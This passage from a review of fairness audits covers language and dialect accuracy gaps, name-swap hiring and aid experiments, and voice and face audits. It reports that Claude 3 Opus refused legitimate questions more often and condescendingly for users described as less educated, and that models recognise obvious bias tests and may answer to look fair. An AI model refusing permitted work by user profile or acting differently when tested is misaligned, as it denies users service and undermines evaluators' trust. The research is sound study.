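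Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The test has only 25 questions, and although the researchers asked each one five times, a single question that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by 4 points. Both models' low Greek scores could easily come from one or two badly worded questions. The test also covers no languages from South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, where models score lowest on other tests. *The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026), for example, found that models consistently did best in Western European languages and much worse in South Asian and African languages that are low-resource (having little digital text).

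Translation shows a much clearer gap between languages than exam questions do. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translated texts through a sequence of languages and back, and a judge scored the results. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of high-resource languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model on the low-resource sequences, Qwen3.5-397B, scored only 64.4. Mistakes can build up along a sequence, so 79.4 is not the model's accuracy in any one language. A multiple-choice exam can easily miss this kind of weakness, because choosing among four answers requires much less command of a language than writing it does.

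### How the gaps have moved

Accuracy gaps between languages have been large, and newer models have not always narrowed them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) includes a test with roughly 500 questions in each of several African languages. OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English and 6.1% in Amharic, while the later GPT-4o mini scored 93.9% and 42.7%, so the gap fell from 74 points to 51. But in Northern Sotho the score rose less than in English, from 26.9% to 37.4%, so the gap grew by 3 points.

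*M-GATE* (2026) tracked translation scores over successive model releases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for low-resource languages and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource ones, which narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The gap narrowed partly because the high-resource scores had little room to rise. The average shortfall from a perfect score was 3.7 times as large for low-resource languages as for high-resource ones at the start, and it is still 3.3 times as large. The best recent models score about 0.74 on low-resource languages, well above the 0.51 average.

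Older benchmarks now show little difference between the strongest models. On the corrected MGSM, the gap between the best and worst language is at most 2 points for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Global MMLU, Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor Fable 5 by 0.4 points in a single run. The benchmarks are still useful for smaller and cheaper models, as GPT OSS 20B's Swahili score shows. People who can't afford the best models are likely to use these cheaper ones.

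### Reasoning questions in African American English

Dialects have received less attention than languages. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called ReDial, for which 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) rewrote 1,216 questions about programming, maths, logic and planning in their dialect. The speakers checked that each other's wording sounded natural. People who did not speak the dialect then checked that the rewritten questions kept the essential information, with GPT-4o flagging possible mistakes.

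Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in AAVE.

| Model | Standard English (%) | AAVE (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 1.69 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 | 1.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 1.19 |
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 1.24 |

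GPT-4o's gap comes mostly from the 240 planning questions, which ask how long a set of tasks would take if some could run at the same time. Its accuracy on them fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in AAVE, which accounts for about 9 of the 11.6 points. An instruction to reason step by step raised the AAVE score to 66.2% and left the standard English score almost unchanged. AAVE may therefore have lowered accuracy more by making GPT-4o less likely to work through the problem before answering than by making the question harder to understand. That would also fit the small gap for o1-preview, which always reasons first. Most leading models now do the same, so o1-preview's 2.6-point gap is probably a better guide to them than GPT-4o's, although the gap in newer models could be larger or smaller.

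Lin and colleagues also altered the standard English questions artificially, including by using rules to insert features of AAVE grammar. Accuracy fell, but by less than with the human rewrites. They conclude that rules don't capture the conversational habits of real speakers, so a test built on rules would understate the gap. But the human rewrites might have made some questions less precise, which would exaggerate the gap. The checks make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

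In the PISA study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 96.0% in Bokmål, the written form of Norwegian that most Norwegians use, and 92.0% in Nynorsk, the other written form. That is a difference of one question, and the gap for GPT-5.1 was smaller.

A model can answer dialect speakers correctly and still treat them unequally. It might judge them unfavourably, or rewrite their words in standard English without being asked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits this unrequested rewriting.

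### Users described as less educated or less fluent

A model might also give worse answers to the same question because of information it has about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* by placing a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. The test used 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

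On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when given no user biography. On the science questions, only Claude showed a clear drop, and GPT-4 showed no significant one. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Country made little difference among highly educated users, except that Claude was less accurate for Iranians.

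Some of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues scored the same as wrong answers. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt included no biography. One refusal said that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure.

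The design shows that the biography itself changed the answers, but the effect may differ in size in ordinary use. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, and the researchers acknowledge that their computer-written biographies were exaggerated. However, a model that remembers earlier conversations might infer the same details. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

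### The cost of a correct answer

The cost of an answer also varies by language, and accuracy scores don't measure this. Developers who build on these models usually pay by the token, a word or piece of a word, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Sapenov and Savelka found that accuracy tended to be lower in languages where the questions cost more, with a correlation of −0.48 for Claude and −0.34 for GPT-5.1. Claude's reasoning was also longer in languages that needed more tokens for the question, which added to the extra cost. The link to accuracy is tentative because the study used only 25 questions, but developers pay more in languages that need more tokens whether or not the answer is right.

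Users can also lose time. Someone who has to rephrase a question in standard English before getting a useful answer has received worse service, but a test made up of independent questions does not count the extra attempts.

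## Text experiments that change only a person's name, race or dialect

An auditor can test a language model for unequal treatment even when a task has no correct answer, such as scoring a job application. The auditor gives the model the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and compares the scores.

This paired-input design comes from field experiments on employers. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers began sending actors to apply for jobs in person. Others later sent written applications, which are easier to keep identical. In a classic experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious résumés with white- or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names drew more interview invitations in every industry studied, according to *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues,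 2024), which applies the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

### Why the documents must be identical

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, began by having GPT-3.5 score 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants scored a 5 more often than white applicants did, but white applicants more often scored at least a 4. Neither result could show bias, because the groups might have differed in their qualifications.

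They then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the name, the pronouns and other clues. If $Y(x_i, c)$ is the score for application $x_i$ with cue $c$, the average effect of signalling a Black applicant instead of a white one is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,Y(x_i, \text{Black}) - Y(x_i, \text{white})\,\right]$$

Each applicant's qualifications appear in both terms and cancel out, so any difference comes from the cue or from chance. Because a model can give the same text different scores, Armstrong and colleagues ran 50 trials with each résumé, a repetition that a human employer would notice.

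These experiments measure only the effect of the cue they change, such as a name. A model that never saw applicants' names would pass, even if it favoured kinds of experience more common in one group. Gaebler and colleagues therefore regard the method as a conservative test of unequal impact.

### What else a name suggests

A name can also suggest someone's social class or country of birth. Armstrong and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing 32 names from a published list, all about equally likely to suggest a working-class or middle-class person and unlikely to suggest an immigrant. But when they asked GPT-3.5 to write résumés for the same names, it gave people with Asian and Hispanic names foreign degrees, foreign jobs or non-native English. The model apparently still linked these names to immigration, so a lower score for such a name could reflect assumed immigrant status as well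 as race.

A name can also be too weak a cue. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each fictional applicant's race and gender, and in most cases the answers matched the intended race and gender more than 90% of the time. Without a check like this, a finding of no difference could mean that the model did not pick up the cue.

### Audits that point in opposite directions

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) compares eight earlier audits of language models. Two found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, four found penalties, and two had mixed results.

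In a working paper by Gaebler and colleagues, eight models on average scored women moderately higher than men, and generally scored Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, supplied only the résumé, or moved the job to a mostly white school district in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), hypothesises that the pattern may come from post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct biases. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had also found that Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white people in yes-or-no decisions.

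Armstrong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave modestly lower scores to women in occupations where most workers are men, and to people of colour in fields with a larger share of white workers. An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) found penalties in hiring decisions by five models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports that some systems discriminated by race and gender in another simulation of résumé screening, and that Black men were especially affected.

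An, Huang and colleagues found in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* that the models favoured women but penalised Black men, a pattern that comparing by race alone could hide.

The studies used different models, applications and names, so it is hard to say why they disagree. But Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found gender bias in both directions in the same two models. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B preferred candidates with women's names when choosing between job candidates, but offered them lower salaries when setting pay for one candidate at a time. This suggests that the way an auditor asks the question could affect which group the model appears to favour.

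### Rating and ranking requests for aid

Lukk tested this idea with 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. Fourteen models rated individual requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, and divided $10,000 among them.

| Compared with white claimants | Rated alone (points, with 95% interval) | Ranked side by side (positions, with 95% interval) |
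|---|---|---|
| Black claimants | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic claimants | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian claimants | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants. For Hispanic claimants, the ranking penalty might be due to chance, and Black claimants lost their advantage without a clear penalty. All the differences are small. A gap of 0.067 positions amounts to losing one place once in about every 15 rankings.

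When the requests in a prompt were identical except for the names, the median model divided the money equally every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split it equally in only 32% to 38% of the prompts that varied race. Lukk also wrote disguised prompts that gave each claimant a different story. Each race appeared with each story equally often across the whole set, so an effect of race could still be measured. In these prompts, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups rose from $36 to $121.

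Lukk concludes that tests with obvious pairs understate the disparities models show on more realistic prompts. That may be right, but the increase from $36 to $121 is weak evidence for it. The figures average the size of each model's gap, regardless of direction, so random variation can only increase them. Requests with different stories produce a lot of this variation, whereas equal splits produce none.

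The stated cause of someone's need had a much larger effect than race or gender. Claimants whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it.

### Hiring, lending and triage in current models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They paired each of 12 fictional profiles with each of 40 full names, making 480 applications per field. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

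Before collecting data, the researchers chose as their main test whether the difference between Black and white job applicants reversed between rating and ranking. They found no sign of a reversal. The difference between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three question formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against white ones, and women against men). With so many tests, about two would look significant at the usual 5% level even if no real differences existed. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the largest $k$ for which

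$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{36} \times 0.05$$

The $k$ smallest p-values then count as significant. None of the 36 comparisons passed.

Black applicants' average rating was 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074). The lending result has a p-value of roughly 0.003, above the 0.0014 threshold for a single result to pass on its own. Both differences are about half the size of Lukk's and in the same direction, which fits a small rating advantage for Black applicants better than no effect. In triage, however, the difference was only 0.003 points.

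Most tests ran with the models' reasoning turned off. When the researchers turned it on for two models, the rating advantage in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. That rerun covered only one field, but it suggests the main results may overstate the advantage in systems that reason before answering.

In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 0.2 percentage points lower than for white applicants, a gap well within the range expected by chance. Having the models submit their decisions through a software function, as an automated hiring system might, made no clear difference either.

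### Which effects the null result excludes

A comparison that fails to reach significance may simply have too little data. An equivalence test asks instead whether the data rule out an effect of a given size. The auditor chooses a margin $\delta$, and the test rules out effects that large, in either direction, if

$$|\hat{\tau}| + 1.645 \times \text{SE} < \delta$$

where $\hat{\tau}$ is the estimated effect and SE is its standard error. The left-hand side is the bound, the largest effect that the data still allow by this test. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as their margins: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings.

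| Comparison of Black and white applicants | Smallest effect the test would usually detect | Bound | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating | 0.064 | 0.084 | 0.090 |
| Hiring, ranking, original data | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| Hiring, ranking, with added data | 0.074 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Lending, ranking | 0.132 | not reported | 0.067 |
| Triage, ranking | 0.232 | not reported | 0.067 |

The original data could not rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as Lukk's. The researchers collected five times as many rankings in total, which lowered the bound from 0.174 to 0.052. They decided on the larger sample after seeing the first result, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than if they had planned it from the start, but they had fixed the margin beforehand and disclosed the change.

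In lending and triage, the ranking data are too imprecise to rule out effects as large as Lukk's. Even if the estimated difference in lending were zero, its standard error of 0.047 would leave a bound of 0.077. The study rules out effects that large for ratings in all three fields, but for rankings only in hiring. It does not rule out smaller effects, which could still matter to people near a cut-off if a system judged thousands of applicants.

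Vohra and Ravikiran also checked their method by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. The method estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval, from −0.07 to 0.22, included zero. The method can therefore detect large disparities, but not ones as small as Lukk's.

When the researchers reran Lukk's own requests on the five models, both effects were in the original direction, but neither was statistically significant. Something about the aid requests might therefore have caused the reversal. It might also have occurred because the ranking prompts allowed ties, whereas those in the original study asked for an order of priority.

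### Ties and test recognition

The equal splits in Lukk's obvious pairs may occur because models recognise a bias test and give the answer that looks fair. Vohra and Ravikiran examined this possibility with four kinds of ranking prompt. Then, in a new session, they showed each model the prompt it had been given and asked what the prompt was for, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open one.

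| The four applications in the prompt | Prompts ranked as a tie (%) | Called a bias test, multiple choice (%) | Called a bias test, own words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, with names of different races | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood, with names from one group | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Different, with names of different races | 0 | 70 | 2 |
| Different, with names from one group | 0 | 74 | 5 |

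The models clearly detect the obvious tests. But they also rated applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood as equal, so the ties are not specific to race. The ties might occur because the models detect a test or because the applications are equally good. These results can't separate the two explanations, since the models labelled prompts as bias tests equally often whether the applicants differed in race or in a hobby or neighbourhood.

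Ties are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do with applications that differ. The disguised prompts are more informative, and when the models described them in their own words, they almost never called them bias tests. The 70% from the multiple-choice question is misleading, because the models chose "bias test" slightly more often for prompts that did not vary race. Listing that option probably suggested the answer.

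### List position and a hidden difference in quality

The order of the applications also affected the rankings. Applicants listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations (0.11 positions), while the largest demographic effect on the same outcome was 0.049. But the interval for the difference between the two effects included zero, so the study doesn't establish that position matters more than race or gender. An employer can remove most of the order effect by shuffling the applications and averaging several rankings.

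A paired design is meant to remove differences in application quality, but one of the study's own checks shows how easily it can fail to do so. When the researchers reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points. The researchers then found that their schedule had given each application only some of the names, so the applications with Black names were weaker, averaging 2.96 under the original wording compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the apparent penalty shrank to 0.01.

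### Emergency triage with the patient's race stated

An auditor can also state a person's race outright, which is a stronger cue than a name and hints less at class. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) did this in *Disparity Laundering* with 120 real emergency cases, changing only the word for the patient's race. Five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) rated each patient from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index, a standard triage scale.

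When the models answered alone, they gave the Black and white versions of a patient different urgency levels in 574 of 7,200 comparisons, or 8%. They rated the Black version more urgent in 462 of these and the white version more urgent in 112. Each of the five models gave the higher urgency level to the Black version more often.

Wang and colleagues then formed teams of five copies of the same model. The copies discussed each case for two rounds before a final step combined their answers. The researchers tested each of the five models in four arrangements, which differed in which copies could read each other's answers. In all 20 combinations, the team gave Black patients more urgent levels on average, with gaps of 0.019 to 0.069 levels. A gap of 0.069 would arise if about 7 in 100 patients moved up one level.

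These 20 results are not independent confirmations, because every team saw the same 120 cases. But the gap also favoured more urgent care for Black patients in 57 of 60 repeated runs, and it was zero in the other three.

The paper's claim that every model has an arrangement that amplifies the bias is less convincing. The copies gave their first answers before any discussion, so each model's initial gap should differ across the four arrangements only by chance. But Mistral's initial gap ranged from 0.022 to 0.086, a spread as large as the changes the paper attributes to discussion. Discussion seems not to have changed the bias overall, since the gap averaged over all 20 combinations was 0.044 both before and after.

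Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing the race words from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 in any combination. By then, the copies' triage levels already differed between the two versions. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing the patient's race before the copies read the case eliminates the gap because it makes the two versions identical. This barely changed accuracy.

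Comparing accuracy by group would not have revealed the disparity, since the models were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed it either. In one rerun, none of the 1,983 explanations for diverging decisions mentioned race.

Triaging Black patients as more urgent can lead to unnecessary tests and take staff away from patients who need them more. The result contrasts with that of Vohra and Ravikiran, who found a near-zero difference in triage ratings. They used names instead of stated race, fictional patients instead of real cases, and mostly larger models, any of which could explain the contrast.

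### Dialect as an indirect cue

People also reveal their background through the way they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a study by Hofmann and colleagues that later appeared in *Nature*, adapted a method from linguistics called the matched guise. In the original method, listeners judge a speaker from recordings in different accents or languages. Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and standard English, then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with a given adjective. In simplified form, the score for adjective $a$ over $n$ pairs of texts is

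$$q(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{P(a \mid \text{African American English text}_i)}{P(a \mid \text{standard English text}_i)}$$

A positive score means the model links the adjective more strongly to writers of African American English. Some experiments used pairs of texts with the same meaning, while others used texts that also differed in topic, as real writing does.

The models linked the dialect to words such as "ignorant" and "aggressive", although they described African Americans fairly positively when asked directly. Across 37 adjectives, the less favourable a word was, the more strongly the models tended to associate it with the dialect (rank correlation −0.64). A 2012 study of people's stereotypes about African Americans showed no such relationship.

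The models also assigned speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs and more often chose to convict them or sentence them to death in hypothetical cases. These decisions show a bias, but they are a poor guide to its size in practice, because a real employer or court would have much more information than a short text. The models are also old. Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* lists them as T5, RoBERTa and versions of GPT up to GPT-4.

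Training on human preferences widened the gap between models' explicit statements and their associations with African American English. The reward model, which scores answers during this training, may contribute to this. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models often scored mainstream English higher than African American English and were about 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in the dialect.

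### Dialects side by side

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing groups within one prompt reveals hidden bias better than judging each group separately. According to Lukk's summary, the paper also found that such comparisons were more closely related to the models' decisions.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each with one version in African American English, on 12 traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions less favourably even when rating each tweet separately, and the difference usually grew when they rated both versions together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama did not show the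 increase consistently.

This is nearly the opposite of the result for names, where side-by-side comparison led to ties. The results probably differ because two applications with different names are otherwise identical, while two tweets in different dialects differ in every line, which gives a model something to compare.

Some of the difference may be due to formality. Paid workers had rewritten the dialect tweets in standard English and could have made them tidier. In the separate ratings, the largest effects were for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe the writing as much as the writer, while the effect for determination was negligible. A third version in casual standard English would help separate formality from dialect.

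Naming the dialect in the prompt did not generally reduce the bias, and in side-by-side comparisons it increased the difference for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Hofmann and colleagues obtained positive descriptions when they asked models about African Americans, but labelling a tweet as African American English is a different kind of prompt, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

### Four varieties of English

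A test that compares only African American English with standard English can't show whether a model is responding to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Abdullah and Orji, at Dalhousie University in Canada, therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which come from the same country but differ in prestige. They wrote 260 sentences in all four varieties and had ten open models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

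The bias also appears in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested models on stereotypes about dialect speakers in Germany. As Kondapally and colleagues describe it, the paper found that the models judged some dialects more negatively than standard German.

In an interview with Smith published in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (2026), Abdullah says that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss the bias because it lies in the probabilities the model gives to words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible". But a shift in these probabilities matters to a prospective tenant only if it changes the model's answer or a score the landlord uses. That is more likely when applicants have similar scores, since a small shift can then change their ranking.

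## Experiments that change only a voice or a face

Swapping a voice or a face without changing anything else is harder than swapping the name on a job application. Recordings of two people reading the same script differ in pitch, speed, loudness and microphone as well as accent. Photographs of two people differ in expression, lighting and clothing as well as race or gender.

The paired-input design otherwise works the same way for voices and faces. The auditor plays a model the same script in several accents, or asks it the same question about photographs of different people, and compares its scores or advice. The results matter for products already in use. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that some companies have AI transcribe recorded interview answers and score the candidates.

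### Synthetic and human stimuli

A speech synthesiser can read one script in many accents at the same volume, and voice conversion can give an existing recording a new voice. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of how subtitle errors affect viewers' opinions of a speaker, used ElevenLabs to make two new soundtracks for each video, one with a Hindi-accented voice and one with an American voice. Both closely matched the timing of the original speech. But the researchers used different settings for the two accents, partly to make sure the American one was noticeable, so the soundtracks may have differed in more than accent.

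Synthetic speech also differs measurably from human speech. *An evaluation study of consonants in synthetic speech* (2026) compared the two on eight acoustic features and found significant differences in 53% of tests for one group of conventional systems and 39% for voice-cloning systems. Even with cloning, fricatives (consonants such as "s" and "f") differed significantly in more than half of the tests. Consonants help make an accent recognisable, so a synthetic accent could be weaker or stranger than a real one.

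Asking listeners whether an accent sounds natural is an unreliable check. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners strongly associated foreign accents with lower naturalness, whatever criteria the researchers gave them, even though the processed recordings kept most features of the original human speech.

Human recordings avoid these problems but introduce other differences between speakers, such as volume. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested six models that judge speech and found they consistently rewarded louder audio. If one group's recordings happened to be quieter, a model that responded only to volume would appear biased against that group. Auditors can equalise the volume, but they can't remove every such difference, so they need many speakers per group.

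Generated faces involve a similar trade-off, because an image generator can keep the pose and background constant but may add its own stereotypes or visual flaws. Researchers can also keep the sound constant and change only the picture. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) paired identical recordings of native speech with different faces and found that the effects on models' judgements of the speech differed between English and Korean settings.

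### VIBE's five open-ended tasks

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in what audio models write about a speaker. They gave 12 models recordings of real people and five tasks: suggest hobbies for the speaker, write a short story for them, profile them as a customer in a luxury shop, cast them in a television show, and review them as a job candidate.

The researchers held the content fixed by using collections of recordings in which everyone reads the same text. For gender, 91 actors each performed the same 12 neutral sentences in six emotions. For accent, 406 people with six different first languages each recorded the same paragraph once, with equal numbers of women and men. A second accent collection had only 24 speakers, but each read the same 400 sentences, after the researchers had removed any that mentioned gender, age or race. The words therefore can't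 explain a difference between groups, but the acting could explain a gender difference if men and women tended to perform anger or sadness differently.

A language model then extracted attributes such as occupation or hobby from each answer. A human checker agreed with 97.2% of a sample of 2,280 extracted values. For each attribute, let $P_g(v)$ be the share of group $g$'s answers that have the value $v$, and let $\bar P(v)$ be the average of these shares over all groups. The distance measure for $G$ groups is

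$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 - 1/G} \times \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\left|P_g(v) - \bar P(v)\right|$$

The inner sum measures how far one group's answers are from the average, and the first fraction scales the result to between 0 and 100. With two groups, the score is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change to match the other group's. If a model suggested cooking to 40% of women and 20% of men, and hiking to everyone else, it would score 20. A task's score is the average over its attributes.

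| Task | Average score, gender | Models with a significant gender difference (of 12) | Average score, accent | Models with a significant accent difference (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on hobbies | 14.0 | 12 | 12.3 | 6 |
| Story | 12.1 | 12 | 9.9 | 6 |
| Luxury shop | 10.6 | 12 | 11.7 | 3 |
| Casting | 6.1 | 12 | 8.3 | 3 |
| Candidate review | 1.9 | 5 | 2.3 | 1 |

The accent columns come from the 406-speaker collection. Average scores for gender and accent are similar, but the evidence for gender is much stronger, with 53 of 60 tests significant, compared with 19 of 60 for accent. The score can't be negative, so chance differences between small groups always push it up. To allow for this, the researchers reshuffled the group labels 10,000 times and checked how often chance produced a score as large as the observed one. They reshuffled labels by speaker rather than by recording,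 which avoided the overconfidence that affects several of the speech and X-ray audits described earlier. One small Gemma model's score of 16.4 for accent on the advice task was not significant, while another model's score of 5.6 was.

The second collection gives some support to the accent results. Models that scored high on one collection tended to score high on the other (rank correlation 0.76). Advice again had the highest average and candidate review the lowest.

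The largest score was 45.9, for the gender difference in advice from the model DeSTA. By the formula Lin, Hirota and colleagues use, about 54% of the answers for the two groups would still overlap at that score, although they write that it means the answers barely overlap. The differences follow familiar stereotypes. DeSTA more often suggested cooking and yoga to women and hiking and martial arts to men, and in stories it cast women as nurses and waitresses and men as mechanics and jazz musicians.

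It is debatable how much of this is harmful. The advice prompt told the model to use "the implicit context from the audio", which is close to asking it to guess what sort of person is speaking. It is also not clear that someone who is advised to try yoga instead of hiking has lost anything. A shop assistant's guess at a customer's budget, or a lower estimate of what a job candidate should earn, would be more serious.

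The low scores on candidate review are weak evidence that the models would treat real candidates equally. The supposed interview answer was one of the actors' neutral sentences or the standard paragraph, so it contained nothing about the job. Most models gave nearly everyone average competence and average pay, and four of the 12 scored exactly 0 for accent. The researchers warn that a model can get a low score by ignoring the speaker.

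### FairLens and judgements from a face

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asks questions that a model should often answer by ignoring the person's face. The study showed eight vision–language models 1,505 photographs of adults' faces and asked 69 questions about each one, covering hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. Some of the 38 multiple-choice questions gave the model the evidence it needed, for example by stating that a candidate met every requirement before asking whether to shortlist them. Others asked for something that a face can't show, such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse, and the right answer was "cannot tell".

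Soundness is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly in this sense. The parity gap is how much groups differ in how often they received an adverse answer, such as "suspect" or "do not invite". The association rate is how often a model assigned a role or status when it should have said "cannot tell", and the association gap is the difference in that rate between groups.

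| Model | Soundness (%) | Parity gap (points) | Association rate (%) | Association gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 1.2 | 31.9 | 8.1 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 82.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 |

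Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest association gap because it almost always guessed, regardless of who was in the picture. An audit that measured only differences between groups would have ranked it the fairest of the eight models on this measure. Khazaie and colleagues conclude that unsupported inference is a bigger problem than unequal treatment, and the table supports this for the weaker models. Average soundness was 82.2% in hiring but 60.0% in legal questions and 56.5% in healthcare, where more of the questions could not be answered from the picture.

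The scoring may partly explain GPT-5.2's middling soundness. Its weakest field was hiring, at 67.4%, and 15 of the 21 hiring questions had no "cannot tell" option. A model that declined to judge a candidate from a photograph would have lost marks on those questions, even though it had treated everyone alike.

The gaps and ratios again give different impressions. In healthcare, InternVL3 gave adverse answers about 0.9% of the time for Black people and 0.1% for Asian people, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of 9. That ratio is unreliable because the test included only 171 Asian people and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer. The 0.1% is therefore probably a single answer, and one more would have roughly halved the ratio. Qwen2.5-VL's hiring result is based on much more data. The model gave adverse answers to 3.5% of questions about men (roughly 500 answers) and 0.8% of questions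 about women (roughly 90).

The paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals. It also compares photographs of different people, who differ in more than race and gender. Whether someone looks ill or in pain depends partly on their expression. If the women in this collection smiled more often than the men, a model would call more of the men ill even if gender had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 Vision gave adverse healthcare answers for 58.0% of questions about men and 46.2% of those about women, and differences in expression might explain some of that gap.

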